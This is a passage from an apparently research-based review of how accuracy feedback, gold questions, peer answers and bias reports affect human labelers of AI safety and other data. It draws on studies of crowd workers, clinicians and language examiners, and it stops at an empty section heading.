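A labeler's demographic group is a weak predictor of her labels. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier studies in which individual behavior and moral values predicted safety labels better than broad demographic categories. A developer therefore probably can't explain a labeler's strictness by her age or ethnicity.

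### Answers that people would not give twice

Not every unusual label expresses a considered view. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion or make up their minds on the spot, so many responses are not settled preferences. In one dataset, a labeler rated the same greeting and polite reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a labeler gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. When people in the second dataset rated prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, about one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

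These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the labelers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Personal traits such as demographics and ideology were weak predictors of who would be inconsistent.

The 18.6 percent figure comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset designed around prompts likely to divide people, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary material. The limits of the scale may also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, because someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 has much less room to contradict herself than someone who uses the whole scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

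Their results are a good reason to ask some questions twice. Psychiatrist C would probably give the same score again, whereas the labeler who rated the greeting gave a different one. When a labeler's two answers differ, the developer can show her both and ask which one she stands by. This feedback compares her answers only with each other, so it doesn't pressure her to follow the majority. It will not catch every problem, since a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, even if her colleagues take it to mean "supportive".

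Disagreement also depends on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge pairs of chatbot answers both by scoring each answer separately and by choosing the better one. The students' choices matched their own scores only 60 percent of the time, or 88 percent if ties count as matches. Few of the pairs that students disagreed on in one format also produced disagreement in the other. Chance explains some of this, since only two students judged each pair. Still, a labeler flagged for disagreeing in one format might not be flagged in the other.

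### How majority-made gold teaches conformity

The easiest way to get answers for gold questions is to use the majority label from earlier labelers, which is reasonable for easy items. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, chose some of their test questions because 13 or 14 of 15 people had agreed on them, and used them only to check that workers understood the task. On contested items, the same practice rewards labelers for predicting how other people will answer.

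Suppose Dana, a former nurse, considers one kind of reply about painkillers harmful, and the guideline doesn't cover it. After each test question, the developer shows her the majority's label as the gold answer, and she notices that it is "safe" for eight in ten of these replies. She would score 20 percent on them by marking them all harmful, and 80 percent by marking them all safe without reading them. She may change her labels to protect her score, or because she concludes that the job requires it. If she saw only her score, she would learn the pattern more slowly. Removing low scorers would also make the workforce more uniform, even if nobody changed how they label.

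Now suppose that five labelers, including Dana, judge 100 of these replies. Three call every reply safe and two call every reply harmful. Five people form ten pairs, of which four agree, so agreement is 40 percent. After feedback based on the majority, the two dissenters switch and agreement rises to 100 percent. The majority label is still "safe", so the developer has gained nothing and has lost the information that two of the five labelers thought the replies harmful. If those two were the ones with medical training, the developer may also have lost the right answer.

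Conformity also does damage when everyone accepts that there is a correct answer. In the earlier example, three independent labelers are each wrong on 20 percent of items, but their majority is wrong on only about 10 percent. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of items. If two of them learn to predict the third's answers perfectly and give those answers, agreement rises to 100 percent and the majority's error rate rises to 20 percent. The developer is then paying for three labels that carry no more information than one. The Dawid–Skene method can't repair this, because it relies on labelers making mistakes independently.

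### Seeing other people's answers

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies in which people see another answer before they finalize theirs. Seeing an answer is a more direct influence than learning the majority's habits from scores, so the effects may differ in size.

Peer influence can make labels more accurate. Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to tell two breeds of sled dog apart, read license plates and transcribe short recordings. Some worked alone, while others answered alone first, then saw a partner's answer, discussed it for two minutes and could change their own answer. Discussion reduced errors in all three tasks. In the dog task, the error rate of the majority vote fell from about 20 percent to about 10 percent.

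The conditions favored a good result, because each question had a correct answer, workers chose an answer before seeing their partner's, and they could explain their reasons. They also earned a bonus for being right, whether or not they agreed. But the benefit did not last. Workers who had discussed earlier items did no better when they worked alone again. In a second experiment, on the nutrients in meals, workers later did better alone only if they had received expert feedback and the new questions involved the same concept.

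When people worked alone, adding more of them did not bring the majority's error rate on the dogs below about 20 percent, because they tended to misjudge the same pictures. A developer who used the majority's answers as gold labels would have marked workers' correct answers on those pictures as wrong.

Suggestions from a language model can have a similar influence. Schroeder and colleagues had 410 workers tag quotations from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines, and showed only some of the workers tags suggested by a model. Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers on a quotation chose about 40 percent of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 percent. The share of suggested tags that all five workers chose rose from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident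 but were no faster.

Unassisted workers applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to 4 of 200 quotations, while workers who saw the model's suggestions applied it to 19. The model's measured performance also rose, from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because the researchers were comparing it with labels it had influenced. The increase in agreement was therefore not evidence of improvement, and because the themes had no independent correct answers, the experiment can't establish whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

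In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result when they trained a model on 200 expert-labeled tweets and gave its suggestions to one group of students. On test tweets, those students matched the experts 91 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for students without suggestions, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 instead of 0.48. They rejected more than a quarter of all suggestions, so they were not merely obeying the model.

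However, the test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model, and its suggestions for them matched the experts' labels 97 percent of the time. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68 percent of the time. The 20-point gain is therefore a best case, because labelers who followed a suggestion were almost always agreeing with an expert. Suggestions make labelers agree more with the source of those suggestions, so their value depends on how accurate that source is on the items being labeled.

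### Safeguards for honest disagreement

Feedback should cite the guideline rather than colleagues' answers. Telling a labeler that the guideline treats warnings about dangerous mixtures as safe gives her a rule for the next case, while telling her that four of five colleagues marked a reply safe teaches her to think about her colleagues. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that developers can get consistent labels by relying on guidelines, since the group with detailed guidelines reached 94 percent agreement without seeing anyone else's answers. Those labelers did put their own views aside, but they did so to follow a written rule that others can read and dispute.

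Accuracy scores should count only disagreements that break a stated rule. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes labelers who marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even when the model had responded well. Their job was to judge the model's response, so correcting them is fair. Others objected when the model deflected a problematic remark without challenging it, or asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The gold answer in both cases was "safe", but the policy did not specify how to treat either one. The paper concludes that judging the user instead of the model calls for clearer instructions, and that the other two problems call for a better policy.

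A developer could apply the same test by asking a reviewer to name the clause that a label breaks, before the reviewer sees how anyone else voted. If the reviewer can't name one, the label should not count against the labeler. Excluding these labels makes the accuracy estimate less precise. If 20 of 50 gold questions are matters of judgment, a labeler who gets 24 of the remaining 30 right scores 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 63–90 percent, compared with about 67–89 percent for the same score on all 50. Vague clauses also weaken the test, since a reviewer can claim that almost any unpopular label breaks a rule against "inappropriate" content.

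**Labelers should be able to contest the gold answers.** Experts make mistakes too, and the more accurate a labeler is, the larger the share of her disagreements with the gold that are due to errors in the gold. Suppose that there are two possible labels, 5 percent of gold answers are wrong, and a labeler's mistakes are independent of those errors. A labeler who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees with the gold on 23 percent of questions (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), and the gold is wrong in about one in six of those cases. For a labeler who is right 95 percent of the time, the gold is wrong in half of the disagreements, so if she trusts the feedback, half of the corrections she accepts are false.

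A labeler who contests a gold answer should have to cite a guideline clause or a fact. Someone who did not write the answer should then decide without seeing how other labelers voted, so that the majority opinion does not settle the dispute. If the labeler is right, the developer should correct the answer and rescore everyone who received that question. If the guideline does not cover the case, the developer should extend it or stop scoring the item. These challenges protect workers and show the developer where its own standard is wrong.

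None of the experiments above let workers challenge an answer in this way, so the benefit is unmeasured. Labelers may also keep quiet if a challenge takes unpaid time or might annoy a supervisor. A developer could check for this by planting a few gold answers that it knows to be wrong, leaving them out of everyone's score, and counting how many of the labelers who answered correctly challenge the gold answer.

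## What accuracy feedback does to the quality of labels

Reviews of psychology research have found that feedback improves performance on average but fails to in many cases. Before these reviews, for much of the twentieth century, most psychologists believed that it nearly always helped. Experiments with data labelers are fewer and smaller, and they often combine feedback with warnings, bonuses or dismissal.

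### Evidence from other kinds of work

In *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi summarize their 1996 analysis of 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their performance and people who did not. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with feedback ahead of about 66 percent of those without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people did worse with feedback.

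Chance variation in small experiments explains only some of these losses. If feedback always helped by 0.41 standard deviations and every experiment compared two groups of 20 people, about one experiment in ten would still show a loss. More than one in three of the actual experiments did, so feedback probably does harm in some settings.

Even the average gain of 0.41 standard deviations may be modest for labelers. If the standard deviation of true accuracy across a workforce is 5 percentage points, that gain is about two points.

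In Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, people compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close the gap. They can attend to only a few gaps at once, and feedback changes which ones they notice. A labeler who reads "you marked 12 of 40 safe replies as harmful, mostly safety warnings" will probably think about safety warnings. If she reads "you are one of our weaker reviewers", she may think about her reputation or paying her rent. Those thoughts take attention away from the work and bring up emotions that interfere with it.

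The theory predicts that praise can weaken the effect of feedback just as harsh criticism can, since both direct attention to the person. Kluger and DeNisi found this pattern in their data. They also found that telling people about successes and telling them about failures had the same effect on average, so a supervisor can't solve the problem by reporting only good news. But they compared different experiments, and the ones with praise may have differed from the rest in other ways.

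Feedback also worked better on simple or familiar tasks. According to the theory, people's performance suffers more on difficult tasks when their attention shifts to themselves. This is inconvenient for developers, because new labelers with complicated guidelines need more help than experienced labelers with easy tasks.

Kluger and DeNisi recommend giving feedback only with a clear goal, which keeps attention on the task. For labelers, the goal has to cover both false alarms and misses, because a labeler who only has to reduce false alarms can do so by marking everything safe.

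They also warn that people's wish for feedback doesn't prove that it works, though an influential 1956 review treated it as proof. Many labelers want to know what they got wrong, and they have good reasons to ask, but their accuracy still has to be measured to find out whether feedback improves it.

More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Audit and feedback*, a 2025 review by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, covers 292 randomized trials in which clinicians received data on their own practice. Cochrane, an organization that specializes in summarizing medical evidence, published the review. Most of the clinicians were physicians, and the trials mainly tried to change which drugs they prescribed or which tests they ordered.

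Feedback raised the share of desired decisions by an average of 6.2 percentage points in the trials that compared it with no feedback, with a 95 percent interval of 4.1 to 8.2. The median gain was only 2.7 points. A quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss, and another quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more. Most trials combined feedback with something else, usually education, and those with more additions tended to find larger effects. A developer who only sends out error reports should probably expect a gain closer to the median.

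Gains were larger where clinicians had started from a lower level, partly because the same increase in odds adds fewer percentage points as the starting rate nears 100 percent. Ivers and colleagues estimate that feedback multiplied the odds of a desired decision by 1.47. That would take a clinician who made the desired decision 50 percent of the time to about 60 percent, but one who started at 90 percent only to about 93 percent.

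Larger effects also went with these features:

- data about the individual and not the team
- comparison with top performers or a benchmark
- support from a respected colleague whom the clinician already knew
- discussion or other interactive formats, not only a written report
- help with using the feedback, and a specific plan for improvement

Comparing people with the average of all their colleagues made no clear difference, and neither did the number of things measured. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. Most of these findings come from comparing trials with one another, so they may reflect other differences between the trials. For example, researchers may have repeated the feedback where habits were hardest to change.

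The finding about top performers needs care when applied to labeling. These trials promoted practices that their organizers already considered desirable, so a doctor who copied the best colleagues moved towards those practices. If the guideline leaves a question open, a labeler who copies high scorers may only be conforming. Rankings can also cause harm themselves.

### Showing labelers the answers to gold questions

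Visible gold gives labelers automatic feedback by showing them the correct answer after they have given their own. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested it on Mechanical Turk. Workers drew boxes around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces.

The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. A correctly sized box placed a tenth of its width too far to one side scores 0.9/1.1, or about 82 percent. A missed face scores zero, so the average measures both how carefully workers drew the boxes and whether they found every face.

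Only visible gold did better than ordinary conditions, scoring 75.5 against 73.7. Workers scored 69.1 when paid in proportion to the number of faces, 59.5 when given a bonus for each correct box, and 55.6 when allowed to build on each other's boxes. Two versions of splitting the photographs into smaller jobs gave 67.5 and 71.7.

In the visible gold condition, workers got one gold photograph for every four ordinary ones, at unpredictable points. After submitting their boxes for a gold photograph, they saw how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, and how accurate each remaining box was. They also saw the correct boxes laid over their own.

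The gain of 1.8 points is small, and feedback may not have caused all of it. The researchers also warned workers that poor results on the gold photographs would shut them out of future tasks. Many workers left after a few photographs, which the researchers took as a good sign that the checks were driving some people away. If careless workers left, the average would rise even if nobody drew a better box. The significance test also probably made the difference look more certain than it was, because it compared individual submissions, and only 24 people had produced all the submissions under ordinary conditions.

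Hettiachchi and colleagues then compared three schedules for the gold photographs. Average quality was 75.5 when all the gold came at the start, 75.5 when it came at regular intervals, and 75.7 when it was frequent at first and then became sparser. Although these averages are practically the same, quality declined over time under the first schedule and held steady under the other two. The third schedule put gold at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then at one photograph in twenty after the fiftieth. It used 11 gold photographs in 100, compared with 20 for the regular schedule.

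Warning workers and offering them a bonus produced similar results. With regular gold, the bonus gave 74.7 and the warning 75.5, a gap that chance could easily explain.

The best version, which scored 79.3, kept the sparser schedule and added a banner showing each worker's running accuracy and quality tier. Workers could earn bonuses by reaching set levels, received another gold photograph after failing one, and lost access if they failed three in a row with a low average. Most of the improvement came on photographs with many faces. The researchers think the running score made workers more aware that a few poor results would hurt them. That is plausible, but this version also paid good workers more and removed weak ones, so it is unclear how much the banner contributed.

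Earlier work on other tasks also found modest gains. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gadiraju and colleagues (2015) on four tasks, including spam detection and judging the sentiment of a text. Some workers saw a correction whenever they answered a question wrongly, and others completed a training phase before they started. Training improved performance by up to 5 percent and cut working time by about 40 percent, which would raise hourly earnings by about two thirds for workers paid a fixed fee per task. The experiment used only questions with known answers, so it offers little guidance on how to spread a few gold questions through a large amount of real work.

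Showing the answers has a practical cost as well, because workers who recognize gold questions can pass them on to others.

### Learning how common each answer is

Labelers learn what the guideline means from seeing gold answers, but if four out of five of those answers are the same, they also learn to expect that answer.

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) studied this with 255 workers who judged product search results for an online retailer. For an iPhone search, an iPhone counted as "matching" and an iPhone case as "not matching". Two other labels covered spam and results unrelated to the search. Workers first had to complete 20 training items, and then saw five gold items for every 20 results they judged. When they made a mistake, they were shown the correct answer and why it was correct.

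Five randomly assigned groups of workers received different mixes of gold answers. All of them labeled the same test data, in which about 83 percent of the results were "not matching". The average worker's accuracy rose steadily with the share of "not matching" gold answers, from 69 percent in the group where that share was 8 percent to 79 percent in the group where it was 84 percent.

A person who always answered "not matching" would have scored 83 percent, so this result doesn't show that labeling improved. Workers had learned to favor the most common answer. The majority vote was most accurate, at 87.7 percent, in the group whose gold was split almost evenly between "matching" and "not matching", compared with 85 percent in the group whose gold resembled the test data. This is probably because workers who all expected the same answer made the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove.

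The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether visible gold helped. The groups were also small (17 to 37 workers passed the training in each), and a larger share passed in the evenly split group than in any other. The 2.7-point difference between the two votes is therefore weak evidence for an even split. The steady rise in individual accuracy is stronger evidence that the choice of gold questions shifts a labeler's threshold.

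A developer who introduces visible gold should therefore compare misses and false alarms before and after, using hidden gold with the same mix of answers each time. Otherwise the developer may mistake a shift in the labelers' threshold for better judgment.

### Experts, colleagues and the labelers themselves

Expert feedback is expensive, and several experiments have looked for a cheaper substitute. In *Learning from the Crowd*, Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues asked workers which nutrients the ingredients of photographed meals contain. Each worker judged five meals without feedback, then ten with either one of five kinds of feedback or none, then five more without feedback. Each group had 40 to 45 people, and a dietitian supplied the correct answers.

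| What workers saw after each of the ten middle meals | Change in accuracy from the first five meals to the last five, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.6 |
| An expert's answer, with an explanation | +7.5 |
| The most common verdict of other workers on their answer | −0.2 |
| How the verdicts of other workers were divided | −0.4 |
| The most common answer of other workers | +1.6 |
| How the answers of other workers were divided | +3.0 |

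Labelers who received expert feedback clearly improved, gaining 11.1 points on five ingredients that came up in all three stages, such as beans and avocado. This is some of the best evidence that labelers can learn from feedback, because these labelers received none on the last five meals and the group that never received feedback did not improve.

Other workers' verdicts didn't help, even though they came with explanations of the supposed errors. Those verdicts were right 81 percent of the time overall but only 63 percent for nuts, so a worker who had understood nuts correctly could easily be told she was wrong.

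The gain from seeing how other people's answers were divided is less certain. Its p-value of 0.02 would usually count as significant for a single test, but Mamykina and colleagues tested six groups, and a standard correction for six tests requires a value below about 0.008. If the effect is real, it probably depends on the kind of mistake people made. Most workers left nutrients out and seldom added wrong ones. Only 8 percent correctly said that avocado contains both fat and fiber, but others had named one of the two, so workers who saw the full range of answers could find the nutrient they had missed.

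Labelers who share a misreading of the guideline would get no such help from each other.

Nangia and colleagues (2021) found a similar result with people who wrote difficult reading questions to test language models. Training combined with rounds of feedback based on expert judgments produced harder questions, but judgments by other crowd workers did not. The researchers also used the expert judgments to decide which writers could continue, so the improvement came partly from choosing better writers and perhaps only partly from teaching them.

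Some tasks may not need an outside judge. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues paid workers $1.50, regardless of quality, to write reviews of six products they owned. One group got no feedback. A second group rated each of its own reviews using a checklist, with items such as whether the review compared the product with others. For a third group, a researcher filled in the same checklist and added comments while the worker wrote the next review.

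An expert who didn't know which group each review came from rated the reviews from 1 to 9. They averaged 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with outside assessment and 6.35 with self-assessment. The difference between the two kinds of assessment could be due to chance. Self-assessment gave workers the same criteria the expert had, which seems to have been most of what they needed for this task.

The result has several weaknesses. Ratings by other crowd workers showed no difference between the groups. Only 20 people remained in the self-assessment group for the analysis. The dropout rate was 47 percent among workers without feedback, 61 percent under outside assessment and 78 percent under self-assessment.

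Dropout alone could produce a gap of this size. If half of 100 workers write reviews that score 5 points and the other half write reviews that score 7, the average is 6.0. If a tedious checklist then leads 40 of the weaker writers and 10 of the stronger ones to quit, the average rises to 6.6 even though no worker has learned anything.

This doesn't explain as easily why workers who assessed themselves improved by about a quarter of a point with each review, while those without feedback didn't improve. Dow and colleagues think learning and the departure of weaker workers probably both contributed.

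Self-assessment helps people notice things they already know how to judge. A writer who reads "did you compare this product with others?" can answer the question and add a sentence, but a worker who believes that avocado contains only fiber will reread her answer and approve it. Workers also rated their own reviews 7.9 on average, while the expert rated the same reviews 6.1. A developer can therefore use the checklist to prompt better work, but the workers' scores aren't a reliable measure of its quality.

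### Scores without explanations

In *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation*, Hijikata and Ishizaki (2025) tested accuracy feedback on CrowdWorks, a Japanese platform, where workers told apart two similar species of flower. Each worker labeled 20 pictures and could then choose to label 20 more. Some saw their percentage of correct answers after the first round. Others saw it and could also earn a 25-yen bonus on top of the 50 yen they got for each round. The study's summary gives 645 participants, although the sizes of the three groups add up to 845.

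The researchers called people good workers if they scored at least 80 percent in the first round.

| Group | Good workers who continued | Good workers' scores, round 1 → 2 | Other workers who continued | Other workers' scores, round 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score shown | 80% | 86% → 86% | 82% | 64% → 79% |
| Score shown | 85% | 86% → 86% | 80% | 67% → 80% |
| Score and bonus | 71% | 87% → 85% | 61% | 66% → 85% |

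Seeing the score did not improve workers' accuracy. Weaker workers who saw it improved by 13 points, but those who did not see it improved by 15. Regression to the mean explains part of the improvement in both groups. Practice may explain some of the rest, and so may dropout, if the weakest workers were less likely to go on to the second round.

Hijikata and Ishizaki's conclusion that the score encouraged good workers to continue is doubtful. They compared all three groups at once, and much of the difference came from the bonus group, where many people left. They didn't test the difference between 85 and 80 percent directly. The averages imply that each group had somewhat more than 100 good workers, and in groups that size, chance would produce a five-point gap about three times in ten.

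The bonus group's results are also hard to interpret. Its weaker workers did best in the second round, but 39 percent of them had left, and those who expected to miss the bonus had the most reason to go.

Instructions for telling the flowers apart stayed on the screen throughout, but workers couldn't tell from their scores which pictures they had got wrong. A worker who learned that she got 13 of 20 right would know that she needed to improve, but not how to do it.

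### Direct and relayed feedback at IBM

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour or two per person. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed professional labelers from May 2024 to May 2025 and compared seven inside IBM with 40 who worked for an outside vendor.

Both groups created test conversations for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. A labeler asked a question, checked the passages the chatbot had found, searched for better ones and corrected the answer. She then asked a follow-up question. The researchers wanted conversations that were hard for the chatbot, with many corrections and a wide range of passages.

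The IBM labelers could message the researchers, meet them by video and get individual replies. The vendor's labelers could not message the researchers or meet them by video. The researchers met a vendor representative once a week and handed over their comments in a batch, and the representative decided how to pass them on.

In a small pilot, the IBM group and the vendor's group did similar work, and the researchers told both that their conversations were too easy. Both then improved, but the IBM group improved much more. Its conversations grew to an average of 7.6 questions with 7.0 corrected answers, compared with 4.2 and 3.0 for the vendor's group. Some of this difference is due to length, but the IBM group also corrected more answers per question (0.92, compared with 0.71). Reviewers later accepted 87 percent of the IBM group's conversations and 69 percent of the vendor's.

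Direct feedback may not explain the difference between the groups, even though they started out alike, because they were also paid differently. IBM paid its own labelers by the hour, while the vendor's labelers earned a fee for each accepted conversation. Once the researchers asked for longer and harder conversations, that fee gave the vendor's labelers a reason to do the minimum that would pass. The IBM labelers typically took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation and the vendor's labelers 30 to 45. A pilot with short, easy conversations would not have revealed this difference.

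The IBM labelers also had more experience. Five of the seven had worked in labeling for at least five years, while 16 of the 24 vendor labelers who answered a survey had less than three years of experience. The IBM labelers also reviewed both groups' conversations and may have preferred work that resembled their own. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge the problems with pay and reviewing and say that this was not a controlled experiment. To measure the effect of direct contact, a developer would have to give it to a random half of one workforce, pay everyone the same, and use reviewers who don't know which labelers produced each conversation.

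The study offers better evidence on how feedback helps the developer. The IBM labelers reported confusing instructions and problems with the software. The vendor's labelers had never reported these difficulties, which caused many of the faults that later appeared in the vendor's conversations. The researchers used the IBM labelers' reports to rewrite the vendor's guidelines and training videos. A developer that only sends error rates to labelers would have recorded these faults as the labelers' mistakes.

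### Timing, detail and source

Dow and colleagues describe feedback by when it arrives, how detailed it is, and who gives it. The experiments support some choices about these features better than others.

Dow and colleagues argue for giving feedback while the worker is still thinking about the task. Later comments may reach someone who has forgotten the details or has no more work of that kind. This makes sense for labelers whose projects last days or weeks, but none of the labeling experiments compared feedback given promptly with feedback given later. The closest evidence is that label quality declined in the face-labeling task when visible gold stopped after the start. This favors giving some feedback throughout a project, at decreasing frequency.

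More detailed feedback may work better. A bare percentage did not improve accuracy in the flower task, corrections to individual boxes were associated with a small gain in the face task, and an expert's explanations produced a larger gain in the nutrition task. But these were different tasks with different workers, and Kluger and DeNisi point out that more specific feedback has not consistently worked better in other research. Too much detail may also be hard to use. A sensible message would describe one frequent kind of error, cite the clause it breaks, show an example and explain what to do next time. The Cochrane review supports the last part, since it found that specific plans for improvement were associated with larger effects.

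Labelers who lack knowledge need feedback from a source that has it. In the nutrition task, experts provided that knowledge, but other workers' verdicts didn't. For labelers who know the rule but forget to apply it, a checklist may be enough, and it takes far less time than outside assessment, which took a researcher about 60 hours in the product review experiment. A developer could start with a checklist for everyone and reserve expert time for the clauses where errors continue.

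### Whether the gains last

Feedback can raise accuracy by teaching labelers or by making them more careful while they know someone is checking. Only the improvement from teaching is likely to last after the feedback ends.

In the nutrition experiment, learning lasted for at least five more meals in the same sitting, and the gain was larger for ingredients that workers had seen during the feedback. Talking to a partner seems to teach less, since Ho and Yin found that it had only a limited effect on workers' later performance alone. In the face-labeling experiment, the decline after the early gold questions suggests that part of the effect came from workers taking extra care. None of these studies tested people days or weeks later, and Dow and colleagues state that they did not measure long-term learning.

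A developer can test whether feedback teaches labelers or only makes them more careful by giving it to a random half of them, stopping it after a few weeks, and later testing everyone with hidden gold questions. Some questions should involve the clauses covered by the feedback, and others should involve different clauses. If the labelers who received feedback do better only on the clauses it covered, they have learned those rules and nothing more general. If they no longer do better on any clauses, they were probably just being more careful while the feedback lasted.

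Such a test needs more labelers than most of these experiments had. Suppose that labelers' true accuracy averages 80 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each person answers 50 hidden gold questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting gain of three points, the developer would need about 100 labelers in each half, or about 225 for a gain of two points. Measuring each labeler's accuracy before the feedback starts would reduce these numbers somewhat, because the developer could then adjust for it.

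## Whether telling people about their bias reduces it

A bias is an error in a consistent direction, such as scoring too strictly or favoring long answers. A labeler who is told the right answer to one item can apply it to similar items, but correcting a bias is harder because she has to change a habit by the right amount on items she hasn't seen yet. Researchers have studied whether people can do this longest in language examiners, whom they have given individual reports on their severity and bias since the 1990s.

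### An examiner's report

In *Rater feedback*, Sundqvist and Sandlund (2024) published a template for such a report, based on one they had used with Swedish primary school teachers who grade spoken English. It starts with a table showing the teacher's grades for ten pupils' performances next to the official grades. A bar chart then ranks all the teachers in the group from most severe to most lenient, with the teacher's bar in blue, and two more charts compare how often she and the group used each grade. She is asked to reflect on whether the results match how strict she thought she was, and what, if anything, she should consider in the future.

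The sample table contains one teacher's real grades. On a scale where F is 1 and A is 6, she graded five performances below the official grade, two above it and three the same, so she averaged 0.3 of a grade below the standard. Her grades match those of Rater 201 in *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* (Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues, 2020), the study that used the report. She was slightly strict by the official standard but the third most lenient of the 11 teachers in the study, so one part of her report gave her a reason to grade more generously and the other a reason to grade more strictly.

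After the training, she was the third most severe rater. The average of her content and language scores fell from 0.15 of a grade below the official average to 0.4 below it. She may have adjusted to her colleagues and moved away from the standard she was supposed to apply, although one teacher's shift could have other causes. A developer who sends labelers both a score against gold labels and a comparison with the group can create the same conflict between matching the standard and matching the group.

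### Three decades of trials with examiners

Wigglesworth (1993), in *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency*, studied examiners who rated live and recorded versions of a spoken English test. She showed each examiner how their bias varied with the version and the scoring criterion, then analyzed the next round of ratings. The biases were generally smaller in that round, but the examiners had also attended a group training session, which may explain some of the reduction.

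Elder, Knoch and colleagues (2005) gave individual reports to examiners of writing and also found improvement. Two years later the same researchers found little improvement when they retrained eight examiners online. *An evaluation of an online rater training program* (Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman, 2016) reports that those who liked the program improved more. Knoch (2011) gave examiners of an English test for health professionals several rounds of individual feedback. The examiners were mostly positive about the feedback, but it had no clear effect on their ratings.

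In *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, Huang and Chen (2022) used a stronger design, randomly assigning 93 people with no rating experience to receive feedback once, twice or not at all. Both groups that received feedback ended up less extreme in their severity or leniency than the group that didn't. In a later check, only the group with two rounds of feedback had kept this improvement. The group with one round had instead kept an improvement in how predictably each person rated. There is no obvious reason why one round would preserve one benefit and two rounds the other, so the finding on lasting effects needs to be replicated.

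The most puzzling result came from 11 Swedish teachers, who graded ten performances in June, received their reports by email, spent a day in August on lectures and group discussion, and graded another ten in September. Their agreement on test grades, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 to 0.83. Some of this rise probably came from the September performances themselves, because their official grades were more spread out. A wider spread makes good and weak performances easier to tell apart, and that alone would have raised the figure to about 0.66.

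Meanwhile, the teachers' differences in severity grew. Many-facet Rasch measurement, which separates an examiner's severity from the quality of the performances, put the standard deviation of severity at 0.78 logits in June and 1.34 in September. Logits can exaggerate the increase, because the same difference in grades corresponds to more logits when people grade more consistently. The teachers all graded the same performances, so their average grades can also be compared directly, and the standard deviation of those averages rose only from 0.45 to 0.49 of a grade. The training didn't bring the teachers closer together in severity, but it probably didn't push them much further apart.

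Individual teachers' severity changed a lot, however. Six of the 11 crossed from one side of the group average to the other. Rater 204 went from 0.40 of a grade below the average to 0.49 above it. Sundqvist and colleagues acknowledge that some teachers may have changed too much. They had no group without feedback, so they couldn't rule out that the changes were ordinary variation from one day, or one set of recordings, to the next.

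### Physicians and job interviewers

Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (*"On the same page"?*, 2017) sent 16 physicians who examine medical students a summary of everyone's ratings over 18 months, with a code that let each physician identify only their own. On one of two types of case, strict examiners then raised their marks by 0.37 of a point on a seven-point scale, but this increase was no longer significant after adjusting for the difficulty of the cases. Only eight examiners had worked both before and after the feedback, so the result is only weak evidence that feedback has no effect.

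The physicians also rated their own strictness. Before the feedback, those who called themselves strict tended to give higher marks, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.67 for the two types of case. Afterwards they tended to give lower marks, with correlations of −0.52 and −0.80. Strict examiners should give lower marks, so the self-estimates seem to have become more accurate, unless Sturman and colleagues reversed one of the scales before calculating the correlations. They conclude that the self-estimates became less accurate. If the estimates did improve, the physicians learned how strict they were without clearly changing how they marked. Seven of the 15 who answered a survey said they planned no changes.

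The largest study, Hartwell and Campion's *Getting on the Same Page* (2016), followed more than 100 job interviewers at one organization through over 20,000 interviews. Each year the interviewers received an anonymous list of everyone's average ratings, with no bonus or penalty attached.

After the first report, a typical lenient interviewer's average fell from 5.52 to 5.44 on a seven-point scale, and a typical severe interviewer's rose from 5.20 to 5.23. Hartwell and Campion calculated that regression to the mean alone would have moved these averages to 5.47 and 5.21. The feedback could therefore account for 0.03 of a point of the change among lenient interviewers and 0.02 among severe ones.

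Two interviewers rated each applicant, and the average gap between their ratings shrank by 14 percent, from 0.22 to 0.19 points. These interviewers already had 12 hours of training a year and detailed scoring guides, so they had little room to improve. The study had no comparison group, and later reports had less consistent effects.

### Why the results conflict

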